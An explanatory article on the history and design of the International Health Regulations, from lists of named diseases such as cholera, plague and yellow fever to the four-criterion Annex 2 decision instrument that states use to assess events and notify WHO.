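# The Annex 2 decision instrument of the International Health Regulations and the move from disease lists to all-hazards notification

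## How states reported outbreaks before 2005, and why three named diseases were not enough

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the body of international law on outbreaks and other sudden health threats that may cross borders. They require countries to watch for such threats, report them, and avoid interfering needlessly with travel and trade when another country reports one. According to WHO's overview page *International Health Regulations*, they bind 196 countries, each called a "State Party".

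The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency founded in 1948, administers the International Health Regulations (IHR). Delegates of its member states meet every year in the World Health Assembly, which adopts regulations and chooses the Director-General. According to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), the US government announced in January 2026 that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO, and it no longer regards itself as bound by the IHR. But WHO has questioned whether a member can leave with its dues unpaid.

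For most of their history, the International Health Regulations (IHR) and their forerunners applied to a list of diseases. The 1969 version, IHR (1969), eventually covered only three. Its replacement, IHR (2005), took effect in June 2007 and covers events of any cause, whether infectious, chemical, radiological or unknown. States assess these events using four questions in Annex 2, the "decision instrument". The change also matters outside medicine, because anyone who wants governments or companies to report unforeseen dangers, such as unexpected abilities in AI systems, has to write a similar kind of rule.

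Under the present rules, each State Party designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends the state's urgent messages to WHO. The most important of these messages is a notification, the formal report of an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). The text attached to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. Only WHO's Director-General can determine that an event is a PHEIC.

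States therefore notify events, and the Director-General decides separately whether to declare an emergency. In *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, Baker and Fidler (2006) quote the requirement that a state notify "all events which may constitute" a PHEIC. The state acts early, with whatever its doctors know that day, and is right to notify even if the event later subsides. The Director-General decides later, with outside experts and information from other countries.

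### From cholera to a list of six, and back to three

Cholera spread through Europe between 1830 and 1847, and each government imposed its own quarantine. The rules differed from port to port, and the delays cost merchants money. In 1851 about a dozen European states met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference, which lasted six months, according to WHO's *World Health Report 2007* (2007). The delegates discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever, but states did not agree on a convention until 1892. It dealt only with cholera and concentrated on shipping through the Suez Canal. A convention on plague followed in 1897.

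Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, reduces the system that grew out of these meetings to two obligations. States had to notify each other of outbreaks of specified diseases. They also had to keep their measures against outbreaks elsewhere within limits that science and public health could justify, so that quarantine did not unduly restrict trade. Each obligation made the other acceptable to states, and both lasted for more than a century with little change.

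European and North American governments had a large influence on which diseases were listed, and they wanted protection from what they called "Asiatic diseases". Fidler notes that no disease historically common in Europe entered the main convention until 1926, when typhus and smallpox were added. A longer list was possible, since the Pan American Sanitary Code of 1924 already covered influenza, polio and typhoid, among others.

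In 1951 WHO's members replaced twelve earlier agreements with a single set of International Sanitary Regulations covering six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. WHO's constitution gave the World Health Assembly the unusual power to adopt regulations that bind every member state that does not actively reject them, so the Assembly could in principle have updated the list as medicine advanced. In practice it shortened the list. The 1969 text, which South Africa reprinted in a 1974 statute, omits typhus and relapsing fever, leaving four diseases. (WHO's 2007 history wrongly says the 1969 rules covered all six.) In 1981, after smallpox had been eradicated, the Assembly removed it too. This left cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three diseases that were on the agenda in 1851.

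### How the 1969 rules worked

If a doctor in a port city diagnosed plague in 1975, the national health administration had 24 hours from learning of the first case to notify WHO by telegram or telex, and another 24 to define the "infected area". It had to notify WHO once the clinical diagnosis was reasonably certain, even if laboratory confirmation was still to come. It then had to report the source of the disease, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the precautions it was taking, with new figures at least weekly during an epidemic.

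WHO passed this information to every other health administration and listed the cases in its bulletin, the *Weekly Epidemiological Record*. Publication was automatic, and a government could not consult WHO in confidence first. WHO needed the government's consent to send investigators.

Article 24 made the health measures in the Regulations the most that a state could impose on international traffic to protect itself against the listed diseases. The text set the incubation period for plague at six days, so health officers could treat a suspected carrier for insects and keep them under surveillance for up to six days. If somebody on board a ship or aircraft had pneumonic plague, the form that attacks the lungs, health officers could isolate the passengers and crew for six days. They could not require plague vaccination for entry. They could inspect or treat cargo only if it came from an infected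 area and they had reason to think it was contaminated, and they had to leave letters and newspapers alone. For human plague, an infected area could lose that status as little as twelve days after the last known patient had died, recovered or gone into isolation.

WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), an outline of the reform then under way, gave the reason for these ceilings: without a template, other countries were likely to overreact and damage the one that had reported. With the ceilings, a government could know before reporting an outbreak how far other countries were allowed to go in response. Such limits could be set in advance only because doctors already understood each disease on the list.

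### Where the rules failed

AIDS showed how narrow the list was, because no state had a duty to report a case of HIV or AIDS to WHO. When some governments began to demand AIDS-free certificates from travellers, WHO argued that the Regulations forbade any health document they did not provide for. Fidler finds this argument weak, since it would have outlawed even a scientifically justified certificate for any new disease. Governments mostly ignored it. Officials considered adding HIV/AIDS to the list but decided against it, partly because states were not reporting the diseases already on it.

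By 2007 WHO had counted at least 40 diseases that were unknown a generation earlier. WHO had argued in 2002 that a list of diseases might be out of date within a day of being printed. It also raised an equally important objection, that the occurrence of a disease does not always endanger other countries. The danger depends on the size of the outbreak, how fast it is spreading, and how close it is to a border or an airport. A list of names therefore also includes cases that threaten nobody abroad.

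A longer list of diseases would have left WHO just as dependent on the affected government for news of an outbreak. The 1969 Regulations directed WHO to share other data from its own surveillance programme "when appropriate", but Fidler records only one occasion when WHO published news of a reportable outbreak that the affected state had not supplied. The outbreak was of cholera in Guinea in 1970, and the Director-General conceded at the time that the Regulations did not support publishing the news.

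In WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), staff told the Assembly that countries were reluctant to report outbreaks promptly and frankly because they feared for their trade and tourism, and that this was one of the main obstacles to making the rules work. The fear was reasonable, since neighbouring countries, the United States and European Union countries restricted trade or travel when cholera struck Peru in 1991. WHO cites an estimate that embargoes, lost tourism, and the illness and deaths themselves cost up to US$1.5 billion. But a state that did not report an outbreak faced no penalty. P. Dorolle had already written in WHO's *Chronicle* in 1969 that the regulations were "very often a dead letter", both on notification and on the maximum measures states could impose.

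### What India paid for reporting plague

India's experience in 1994 shows what could happen to a country that did report. The first human cases of plague were reported on 26 August in Bir district, Maharashtra, after a die-off of rats. On 22 September, reports of pneumonic plague came from the city of Surat. *Human Plague -- India, 1994* (1994), published in the bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives these dates but warns that most of the reports were still unconfirmed.

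India reported almost 700 suspected cases and 56 deaths to WHO, as IHR (1969) required. Several countries then restricted travel and trade more than the regulations permitted. Travellers cancelled more than 2 million trips, and India ran a record trade deficit that year. WHO estimates the cost in lost trade and travel at roughly US$1.7 billion.

The alarm over plague in Surat was out of proportion to the outbreak. International experts who visited the city thought that pneumonic plague there had been "probably fairly limited", according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Plague Epidemic Called ‘Limited Outbreak’*. They thought that most cases had occurred in the first week to ten days and that much of what doctors saw afterwards was not plague. By then WHO was publicly asking for an end to the air, sea and trade restrictions that some countries still had in place. The CDC took milder measures,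 stepping up surveillance at US ports of entry and giving air passengers from India written information about the symptoms.

The US$1.7 billion presumably includes losses from tourists who stayed away by choice, as well as the harm done by unlawful restrictions. A finance minister deciding whether to report the next outbreak would care little about the difference. Plague was on the list and India reported it, so neither a gap in coverage nor concealment explains the loss. Other states imposed stricter measures than the Regulations allowed, and the Regulations had no effective means of stopping them.

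### What SARS added

The World Health Assembly asked for a revision of the regulations in May 1995, eight years before the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) made the need for one clear to the public. WHO hoped to finish in 1998, then in 1999, 2000, 2003 and 2004. During this time, its first replacement for the disease list failed in field trials, and the overlap with world trade law took years to resolve.

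In 1997 WHO set up an informal network, later called the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, that took in information from any source, official or unofficial. Fidler reports that WHO used it to identify and investigate 538 outbreaks of international concern in 132 countries between January 1998 and March 2002. These included outbreaks of meningitis, anthrax and other diseases that the IHR did not then cover.

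SARS, a new and severe respiratory disease, broke out in China and spread to other countries in 2003. It passed from person to person, could incubate without symptoms for more than a week, looked like many other illnesses and killed around 10% of the people it infected. It was not on the list, so China had no duty under the IHR to report it. WHO used the methods it had been developing for the new rules, drawing on unofficial information and issuing recommendations to governments. The spread stopped less than four months after SARS was recognized as an international threat.

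The ideas behind the reform predated SARS. WHO's 2002 outline already had a draft decision tree with four tests: seriousness, unexpectedness, capacity for international spread, and international restrictions. SARS supplied the political will. WHO observed that not every country had felt threatened by bioterrorism, but all were worried by a disease that could spread by air travel. Fidler calls the outbreak the "tipping point" of the revision, and the timing fits. In May 2003 the Assembly called for the revision to be completed. A full draft appeared in January 2004, and more than 500 delegates from over 150 states negotiated over it that November. The Assembly adopted the new Regulations on 23 May 2005.

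The WHO staff report of 24 March 2003, which does not mention SARS, already included a plan to have the revised text ready for the 2005 Assembly. WHO staff had presented the same plan to the Executive Board in January. Earlier deadlines had often slipped, so SARS probably did more to keep the revision on schedule than to speed it up.

### What a wider duty to report could fix

A duty to report dangerous events of any cause closes the gap in coverage. If this duty had applied in 2003, China would have had to assess and report a cluster of severe, unexplained pneumonia before anyone had identified the virus.

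Even a broader legal duty to report would not have made health ministries report AIDS cases that their clinics had not noticed. According to WHO, weak health systems in many developing countries failed to detect the disease, and it became an international concern only belatedly, with the first cases in the United States. India had a similar problem with plague, one of the oldest diseases on the list. In 1994 its laboratories could not confirm plague by standard methods. *Follow-up Activities in the Aftermath of the 1994 Plague Outbreak in India* explains that this was because the health ministry, once a world leader in plague diagnosis, had come to believe that the disease no longer existed in the country. Baker and Fidler expected weak local and regional surveillance to limit the new system more than any problem in the national capitals.

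A wider duty to report also does not make governments willing to report. It may make them less willing, because they must then report more events that could frighten trading partners. A separate reform addressed concealment by letting WHO use information from journalists, laboratories and private organisations, and by requiring states to answer when WHO asks whether a report is true. A government gains less from hiding an outbreak if the news will come out anyway. Experts whom WHO consulted in 1995 concluded that, with such wide media coverage, "nothing can be hidden". That was optimistic, because outsiders, like governments, can expose only an outbreak that somebody has noticed.

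Widening the duty to report weakened states' protection against overreaction, the failure that cost India so much. The drafters of 1969 could limit the isolation of plague contacts to six days because they knew how long plague takes to incubate. Nobody can set that limit for a disease that has not yet appeared. As Fidler points out, once WHO gave up the list, it could no longer fix maximum measures in advance, and an early proposal for binding arbitration between states was soon dropped. WHO gained the power to recommend suitable measures case by case, but its recommendations are not binding. States therefore have to disclose more under the newer rules, in return for a vaguer promise about how their neighbours will respond.

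## How the replacement was designed, from syndromes to four questions

WHO first planned to replace the disease list by having states report syndromes. A syndrome is a group of symptoms that a doctor can recognise before a laboratory has found the cause, such as sudden fever with bleeding. The experts WHO consulted in December 1995 could draw on recent outbreaks of cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire. They proposed that a state should notify the syndrome at once and name the disease after confirming the diagnosis.

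When WHO described the scheme to the World Health Assembly in March 1998, it named five syndromes: acute haemorrhagic fever, and acute respiratory, diarrhoeal, jaundice and neurological syndromes. A sixth category covered other syndromes that doctors presumed to be infectious. The first SARS patients would have fitted the respiratory category, but so would many people with ordinary pneumonia. The draft therefore required notification only where a syndrome posed an international threat, and somebody in each health ministry would have to decide which clusters of illness met that condition.

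### The pilot study

WHO piloted the scheme in countries from all its regions, choosing ones with many international links and with surveillance systems of varying quality. Its documents differ on whether there were 21 or 22 countries and whether the pilot began in October 1997 or early 1998. The pilot ended in March 1999. According to WHO's *Revision and updating of the International Health Regulations* (1999), the organisation wanted to evaluate the notification criteria and case definitions, and to identify practical problems in the countries and in its own offices. It also wanted material for training courses and for a handbook to the new Regulations, which suggests that it expected to adopt the scheme. Its expert committee on surveillance endorsed syndromic notification again in November 1998, while the pilot was still running.

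By January 2001 WHO had given up the idea of making syndromic reporting mandatory. It told its Executive Board that syndromic reporting was valuable inside a country but unsuitable for binding regulations, mainly because countries in the pilot had found syndromes difficult to report and nobody could tie syndromes to preset rules for controlling their spread.

The first reason rests on field evidence, although WHO gave the Board no figures, such as how many reports the countries sent, how many outbreaks they missed, or how many reports proved trivial. The reason is still fairly persuasive, because WHO and its advisers had hoped for the opposite result.

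The second reason, which was clear without a pilot, was that one syndrome can have causes that call for different measures. Jaundice may come from yellow fever, which mosquitoes carry, or from hepatitis A, which spreads through contaminated food and water. Spraying an aircraft against insects makes sense for the first but not the second, so no rule for "acute jaundice syndrome" could fix in advance what other countries may do. Fidler shows that the drafters had already run into this problem. Their provisional text of January 1998 left out the detailed maximum measures of the 1969 regulations and said only that measures should be based on scientific risk assessment and public health principles. Yet the committee that met that November wanted to keep both syndromic reporting and fixed maximum measures.

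The four questions that eventually replaced syndromes have the same defect, since an official can answer them without knowing what the disease is. WHO avoided this problem by giving up preset measures and planning to recommend measures during each emergency, which it could also have done for syndromes. The second reason therefore does little to explain why the drafters came to prefer questions about the event, and the problems in the field explain somewhat more.

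### From nine factors to four questions

The pilot had also included an early version of the test that took the place of syndromes. In a paper of December 2000, which it later presented to a civil aviation panel, WHO listed nine factors from a draft algorithm that it had tried out during the pilot. They were meant to show whether an event was both urgent and international:

- a high potential to spread outside the community or country
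- an unexpectedly high death rate among patients
- an unusual or unexpected event
- the country's capacity to contain it
- a high profile in the international media
- the potential for other countries to impose trade or traffic barriers
- a crowded or urban setting
- possible international transport of infected people or contaminated goods
- possible transport of insects or other carriers

Syndromic reporting had needed some test of this kind from the beginning, because only syndromes that threatened other countries were notifiable. WHO kept the test when it stopped using syndromes.

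An official cannot tell from a list of nine factors when to notify. WHO also wanted a system sensitive enough to pick up new diseases but selective enough to bring in only risks of urgent international importance. In May 2001 it commissioned the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control to work out the criteria. According to WHO, experts met at the end of January 2002 and organised a long list of candidate criteria into the basis of a tool, which WHO received at the end of March. Earlier that month, G7 officials had discussed a preliminary version in London at a meeting on preparedness for the intentional use of biological agents. The meeting came five months after the anthrax attacks in the United States, so the drafters were considering deliberate release early on.

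WHO's 2002 outline reduced the test to four decision points. The *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies*, an undated form probably from 2002 or 2003, shows how officials were to answer each one. The form has twelve sub-questions, and a yes to any of them means a yes to the main question above it.

An event was serious if the number of cases or deaths was unusually large for the place and time, if it could have a high impact, or if the country needed outside help. It was unusual or unexpected if nobody knew the cause, if a known disease was behaving strangely, or if officials knew or suspected that somebody had released a chemical, radiological or biological agent, on purpose or by accident. The risk of spread depended on whether similar cases had turned up unexpectedly in other countries, and on anything that made the agent or its carriers likely to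 cross a border. For the last question, on the risk of international restrictions, officials considered whether similar events had led to restrictions before, whether the source was an exported or imported product, whether the area had international tourism, and whether foreign media were paying close attention. Most of the nine factors from the pilot reappear on the form, which has no list of diseases.

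The fourth question fits what WHO planned to do with notifications, although it concerns how other governments will behave and has little to do with how dangerous the event is. Under the 2002 outline, WHO would issue recommendations when there was an imminent risk of either international spread or disruption to travel and trade. A ministry that expected its neighbours to close their borders therefore had reason to involve WHO early, and the fourth question let that expectation count towards notification.

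Two yes answers out of four were enough to require notification. WHO's progress reports do not explain why the drafters chose two rather than one or three, and they mention no trial that compared different thresholds. In March 2003 WHO told the Assembly that it had tested the instrument in its own outbreak work and had begun formal tests with member states. Countries in the South American trade bloc Mercosur also tried it, according to the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Neither report gives results from these tests. Judging by these reports, the threshold was based on expert judgment that states found acceptable. A workshop on the instrument's validity followed only in 2006, after the Assembly had adopted the instrument.

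### How far the case against lists reached

In its 2002 outline, WHO defended the open test with the two arguments already described, that a list soon goes out of date and that a listed disease does not always endanger other countries. The first argument shows that a list is not enough, but it does not rule out using one alongside an open test. In its December 2000 paper, WHO had used almost the same sentence about obsolescence to support a "dual approach", in which states would report both listed diseases and any other urgent international risk. A month later the Executive Board heard only that a list might serve as a "supplementary guide". By 2002 the proposed rules no longer included a list, and WHO said only that its offices would at times list diseases of interest.

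The second argument counts against automatic notification. In August 2004 the Pan American Health Organization explained that states would no longer report cholera as such. They would report outbreaks of urgent international importance, for instance one in an area where cholera was not endemic, one with a new drug-resistant strain or unusual severity, or one that had led other states to restrict trade and travel. A country where cholera returned every year would therefore make fewer alarming reports, but its officials would have to judge each outbreak.

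This reasoning works well for cholera but badly for smallpox. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, so a single confirmed case would alarm every government whatever the circumstances. A few such diseases could go on a list without bringing back the problem WHO had complained about.

### Who wanted named diseases

WHO held regional meetings on its January 2004 draft between March and July that year. WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004) records that states generally accepted the decision instrument, but many wanted to add a list of specific diseases, which the January draft apparently lacked. They disagreed over whether the list should be binding or indicative. One suggestion was that a special committee recommend the diseases, with periodic updates. Other states were satisfied with the open test, given minor adjustments.

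The summary does not name the states on either side. The clearest evidence is in the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Regional Consultation on the Revised International Health Regulations* (2004), which covers meetings in Johannesburg and Harare. Delegates there asked for the text to keep both a disease list and the open concept of an event of international concern.

Neither document gives the states' reasons. Possible reasons are that a district doctor can act on the name of a disease more easily than on four questions of judgment, and that a government has less room to argue that a named disease does not count, but these are guesses. The record identifies the African delegates and refers to "many" other states. WHO posted the written comments of 46 states on its website in 2004, and these may give a fuller answer.

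WHO's staff then rewrote the draft and circulated it in early October 2004. WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the proposal that the chair of the negotiations issued on 24 January 2005, contains the staff's version of Annex 2, including its flow chart. A footnote explains that the chair had left the annex unchanged until a group of experts could look at it.

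That text had two lists. The first contained smallpox, SARS, and polio in areas that had eradicated it, and a state had to notify even a single diagnosed case of these. The second contained nine diseases, including cholera, Ebola and inhalational anthrax. If one of these appeared, the state had to work through the four questions to determine whether to notify. The three diseases on the old list, cholera, plague and yellow fever, all went on the second list, though plague only in its pneumonic form.

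Some states had wanted a binding list and others an indicative one. The new draft included a short binding list and a longer one that only prompted an assessment. This looks like a compromise, though WHO did not call it one.

### The expert group of February 2005

At the end of the November 2004 session, delegates agreed to send Annex 2 to an expert group. The group met in Geneva on 17 and 18 February 2005 under Preben Aavitsland of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Member states in all six WHO regions had nominated its 22 members, of whom 20 attended. One of them, Johan Giesecke, came from the Swedish institute that had worked on the criteria.

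The group's report is WHO's *Instrumento de decisión para la evaluación y notificación de eventos* (2005). It barely changed the four questions, adding only that an event might be unusual for a population as well as for an area or season. The group concentrated on the lists and on how they fitted the chart. Its chart opens with three boxes, one for each list and one for any other event of potential international concern, including events of unknown cause.

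The group also gave a reason for the always-notifiable list. The January draft had said only that a single case was "of international concern". The group wrote that every case of these diseases has a serious public health impact and is unusual or unexpected, and must therefore be notified. Since two yes answers are enough to require notification, a case of smallpox meets the test before anyone asks about borders or trade. The list is thus a set of answers worked out in advance, which saves a health ministry time when time is short. This reasoning is the closest the record comes to a principle for combining a list with an open test, and it gives later drafters a way to decide which diseases belong on the list.

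Polio does not fit the principle very well. The group removed the limitation to areas that had eradicated the disease and listed any polio caused by the wild virus. In 2005, India and Nigeria still had cases every year, so another case there was hardly unexpected. The group presumably had the worldwide eradication campaign in mind, but it did not discuss this in its report.

It also added influenza with pandemic potential, leaving WHO to define the term. It removed inhalational anthrax, Nipah virus and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever from the assessment-trigger list, again without explanation. An open-ended entry for diseases of special national or regional importance replaced them, with dengue and meningococcal disease among the examples.

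To keep the list from becoming outdated, the experts asked that states carry out validation studies every two or three years and that WHO re-examine the instrument, especially its list of diseases, at the same interval. The adopted Regulations require WHO to study periodically how Annex 2 works, but set a deadline only for the first study.

| | Draft of January 2005 | Expert group, February 2005 | Adopted text, May 2005 |
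|---|---|---|---|
| Always-notifiable diseases | Smallpox; SARS; polio in an area after eradication | Smallpox; SARS; polio from wild poliovirus; influenza with pandemic potential | Smallpox; SARS; polio from wild poliovirus; human influenza from a new subtype |
| Stated reason | A single case is of international concern | Every case has a serious impact and is unusual or unexpected | A case is unusual or unexpected and may have a serious impact |
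| Assessment-trigger diseases | Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola, Lassa, Marburg, Crimean-Congo fever, Nipah, inhalational anthrax | Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola, Lassa, Marburg; others of special national or regional importance | As in February, with West Nile fever as a separate entry |
| Deliberate or accidental release | An example of an unexpected event | An example of an unexpected event | Absent from the examples |

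The Assembly kept most of the group's work. The adopted *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* makes two small changes to the always-notifiable box. It replaces "pandemic potential" with a new subtype of human influenza. This is easier to apply because a laboratory can identify a subtype, whereas pandemic potential has to be forecast. It also weakens the wording about impact from "has" to "may have", which is consistent with the group's reasoning because the first of the four questions already counts the potential for a high impact as a yes.

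### The dispute over deliberate, chemical and radiological events

The last row of the table was the hardest to agree on. In December 2000 WHO had not yet taken a position on whether the new rules should cover non-infectious events. In the 2004 consultations, states agreed to include events of biological or unknown origin. They thought chemical, radiological and deliberate events needed further discussion and would involve other international bodies. Several also worried that sharing specimens or data during a suspected attack might conflict with a criminal investigation or national security.

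Mary Whelan, an Irish diplomat who chaired the negotiations from October 2004, describes the dispute in *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (2008). She traces part of the difficulty to gaps in arms control, particularly in the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. A state that reported a suspected deliberate release would, in effect, be telling the world that it might be under attack, or that a weapon had leaked.

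In December 2004, a United Nations panel raised the possibility of the Security Council sending its own experts to a suspicious outbreak and ordering states to comply. Whelan, who was trying to get more than 190 countries to accept binding rules voluntarily, found this unhelpful.

Aavitsland's group kept deliberate or accidental release as an example of an unexpected event. According to Whelan, the group made considerable progress, but the political problem remained. The February session came close to finishing but broke off in the early hours of 27 February, when no delegation answered Whelan's question about whether they could go any further. Delegates left some issues for May, including outbreaks that do not occur naturally, and settled them in the early hours of 14 May. One delegation made clear that it was not joining the consensus.

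The adopted wording avoids the question of intent. The January draft included a bracketed definition of disease that named biological, chemical and radionuclear sources. The adopted definition covers illness "irrespective of origin or source". Annex 2 no longer includes the example about intentional or accidental release, and an example under the first question now mentions hazardous materials that spread "naturally or otherwise". Officials who suspect a poisoning or a radiation leak must still assess it, but the annex does not require them to determine who caused it.

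The change had a drawback. Under the drafts, a suspected release was enough by itself for a yes on the second question. Under the adopted text, an accidental leak of a familiar industrial chemical must qualify as unusual or unexpected on other grounds, or meet two of the remaining three criteria.

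## What Annex 2 requires, step by step

States amended the Regulations in 2024, and the new text took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. After Palestine joined in December 2025, WHO counted 184 of the 197 States Parties as being under the new text. The other thirteen, including Brazil, Italy and Iran, were still under an older version. The old and new versions of Annex 2 differ by only a few words.

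Article 6 sets out the duty to notify and requires a state to assess events in its territory with the decision instrument. The instrument consists of a one-page flow chart and a worksheet that groups eleven numbered questions under the four criteria.

### Three ways into the flow chart

The flow chart opens with three boxes, and an official starts by deciding which one the event belongs in.

The first box lists the diseases that are always notifiable: smallpox, SARS, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and polio. A single case is enough to require notification, so the official skips the four criteria. The older text covered only polio caused by wild-type viruses. The amended text in WHO's 2024 circular omits "wild-type", so the entry no longer excludes strains that evolved from the weakened virus in oral vaccine. Under a footnote, WHO defines what counts as a case.

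Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues point out in *Global Public Health Security* (2007) that this route is quick only where a laboratory can identify the disease. Under the UK Government's protocol for the British focal point, *International Health Regulations 2005*, officials notify WHO within 24 hours of confirming a case. If they strongly suspect one of these diseases but cannot yet confirm it, they may talk to WHO first.

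The second box lists the diseases that trigger an assessment: cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and the haemorrhagic fevers Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. It also covers other diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. The state must assess any event involving these diseases against the four criteria, but it notifies WHO only if the event meets enough of them.

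A training exercise from PPHSN (2017), a disease surveillance network in the Pacific, shows how such an assessment might end without a notification. In an imaginary country, cholera is endemic and seasonal, with about 120 cases and 5 deaths in an average year. In the first three months of this year there have been 75 cases and 3 deaths, all in a remote rural area. Seventy-five cases may be a large number for three months, unless this is the usual season. But the death rate is normal, the disease is familiar, and few travellers pass through the area. The country also exports little, mostly to places where cholera is endemic too, so its trading partners have little reason to close their borders. On this reading, the event meets one criterion at most, and the state need not notify WHO.

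The third box covers any other event of potential international concern, including those of unknown cause. The 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause. The box already covered such clusters, so the addition mostly provides emphasis. Officials must still apply the four criteria to decide whether a cluster is notifiable.

The third box could in principle cover every unexplained illness in a country. WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)* gives a practical limit: a state must assess an event that may meet at least one of the four criteria, and must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two.

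Under Article 7, a state that has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may constitute a PHEIC must also give WHO all relevant public health information, whatever the event's origin.

### The four criteria

| Criterion | Questions on the worksheet |
|---|---|
| Serious public health impact | 1. Are there many cases or deaths for this place, time or population? 2. Could the impact become high? 3. Does the country need outside help to investigate or control the event? |
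| Unusual or unexpected event | 4. Is it unusual? 5. Is it unexpected in public health terms? |
| Significant risk of international spread | 6. Does evidence link it to similar events in other states? 7. Could something carry the agent, or its vehicle or host, across a border? |
| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions | 8. Did similar events lead to restrictions before? 9. Is the likely source a product that has crossed a border? 10. Is there a link to an international gathering or to intense tourism? 11. Have foreign officials or international media asked for more information? |

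A yes to any one question means that the event meets the criterion beside it.

An event can be serious before many people are ill. The printed examples for question 2 include a significant risk with few or no human cases so far, infections among health staff, and signs that a drug, vaccine or antidote is failing. They also include an outbreak in a crowded area or among vulnerable people, such as refugees, children or the undernourished, and the spread of toxic material that could contaminate a large area. Another example is a war or flood that slows the response.

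The answer to question 3 depends more on the country than on the disease. A state can answer yes because it has too few laboratories, trained staff or drugs, so the same outbreak may count as serious in one country but not in its richer neighbour. Considering a country's capacity makes sense because an outbreak is more likely to cross a border if the first country cannot contain it, but answering yes for this reason requires officials to admit that they cannot cope.

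Under the second criterion, an event is unusual if the agent is unknown, or if the source or route of transmission is unknown or out of the ordinary. It is also unusual if patients are sicker than expected, or if the illness does not fit the area, season or population. Annex 2's example of an unexpected event is a disease that the country had eliminated or never reported before. Not knowing the cause therefore counts in favour of notifying, whereas under IHR (1969) a ministry without a reasonably certain diagnosis had nothing to report.

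The examples for the third criterion mostly concern travel and traffic. One is local spread that began with someone who had been abroad in the previous month, had attended an international gathering, or had close contact with an international traveller. Others are contamination that could spread across a border and an event in a busy border area with weak sanitary controls.

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, observe that these examples give more weight to the circumstances than to the agent, and suggest that only an imminent risk of spread is "significant". The drafting history supports this reading. The *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies* listed a pathogen's potential to cause an epidemic as an example under international spread, but the adopted Annex lists it only under seriousness.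 A highly contagious virus in an isolated valley therefore clearly meets the first criterion, seriousness, but whether it meets the third, international spread, is open to argument.

The worksheet gives no numerical thresholds for words such as "large", "high" and "significant". A note at the top makes the examples non-binding. It is unclear whether the note also covers the eleven numbered questions. They appear under the same heading, but each group ends with an instruction to answer yes to the criterion if the answer to any of its questions is yes. Officials therefore have considerable discretion, and later studies tested how consistently they use it.

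### Any two of the four

A state must notify if an event meets at least two of the four criteria. Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways, and 11 of these require notification (six have two yeses, four have three, and one has four). The share of assessed events that require notification may be different, because some combinations are far more common than others.

The six ways of getting exactly two yeses are:

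- serious and unusual
- serious, with a risk of spread
- serious, with a risk of restrictions
- unusual, with a risk of spread
- unusual, with a risk of restrictions
- a risk of spread and a risk of restrictions

Under the written rule, the last of these requires notification even though an official following the flow chart answers no twice before reaching the questions about other countries. Suppose a factory exports biscuits contaminated with a common strain of salmonella, and a few people at home have a mild stomach upset. The event is neither serious nor unusual, but the biscuits have crossed a border and the importing country may well ban them, so the state must notify.

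The chart's layout fits the written rule. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* has one box for seriousness, two for unusualness, two for spread and one for restrictions. If every event that was neither serious nor unusual were ruled out, the chart would need only one spread box, because any event reaching it would already have exactly one yes. A second spread box is useful only for events with no yes so far. If such an event could spread, the official moves to the restrictions box, where another yes makes it notifiable. The biscuits are therefore notifiable under the chart as well.

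They might never reach the chart, however. Under Annex 1, which covers the abilities each state must build, district or regional officials pass a reported event to the national level if they find it urgent. The criteria for urgency "include" a serious impact, or an unusual or unexpected nature with high potential for spread. The biscuits meet neither description. The word "include" allows officials to pass them on anyway, but an official who checks only the printed criteria would not. Trade restrictions are not among those criteria, perhaps because a district health officer can hardly be expected to predict them.

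### How long a state has

Article 6 gives a state 24 hours to notify WHO, but that period starts only once officials have assessed the event, which may be long after the first patient falls ill. The time they take to assess it therefore matters as much as the 24 hours.

Annex 1 sets the earlier steps. Local health workers must be able to detect illness or death above the expected level and report it immediately. The district or regional level must immediately assess the report and pass urgent events to the national level, which has 48 hours to assess them. The country then has 24 hours to notify WHO of any that qualify. WHO may therefore learn of an event up to 72 hours after the national level does, plus the time the earlier steps took.

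This allows more time than IHR (1969), which gave a health administration 24 hours to notify after learning of the first case. The older deadline was practical because officials only had to recognise one of a few named diseases. They now have to judge an event they may not understand, and a notification based on an hour's work could be wrong.

The Regulations do not define when an assessment is complete. A ministry that wanted to delay could ask for one more laboratory result and say it was still assessing. The 48-hour limit is meant to prevent this, and WHO describes it as a requirement. But Annex 1 lists it as a capacity that states must develop and maintain, so a government that misses the limit could plausibly blame a shortage of staff.

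Political approval can also use up part of the 24 hours, even when the focal point can be reached at any hour. In the United Kingdom, the focal point is part of the UK Health Security Agency. According to the UK Government, it needs sign-off from the health ministry before it notifies WHO, even for a confirmed case of an always-notifiable disease.

### After the decision

After notifying WHO of an event, a state must keep it informed under Article 6 about case definitions, laboratory results, the source and type of risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, conditions that affect the spread, and the measures taken. The state must also report difficulties and any help it needs. The information must be "timely", but Article 6 sets no interval for updates, whereas IHR (1969) required new figures at least weekly during an epidemic. WHO must immediately inform the International Atomic Energy Agency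 if the event involves radiation or another matter within that agency's competence.

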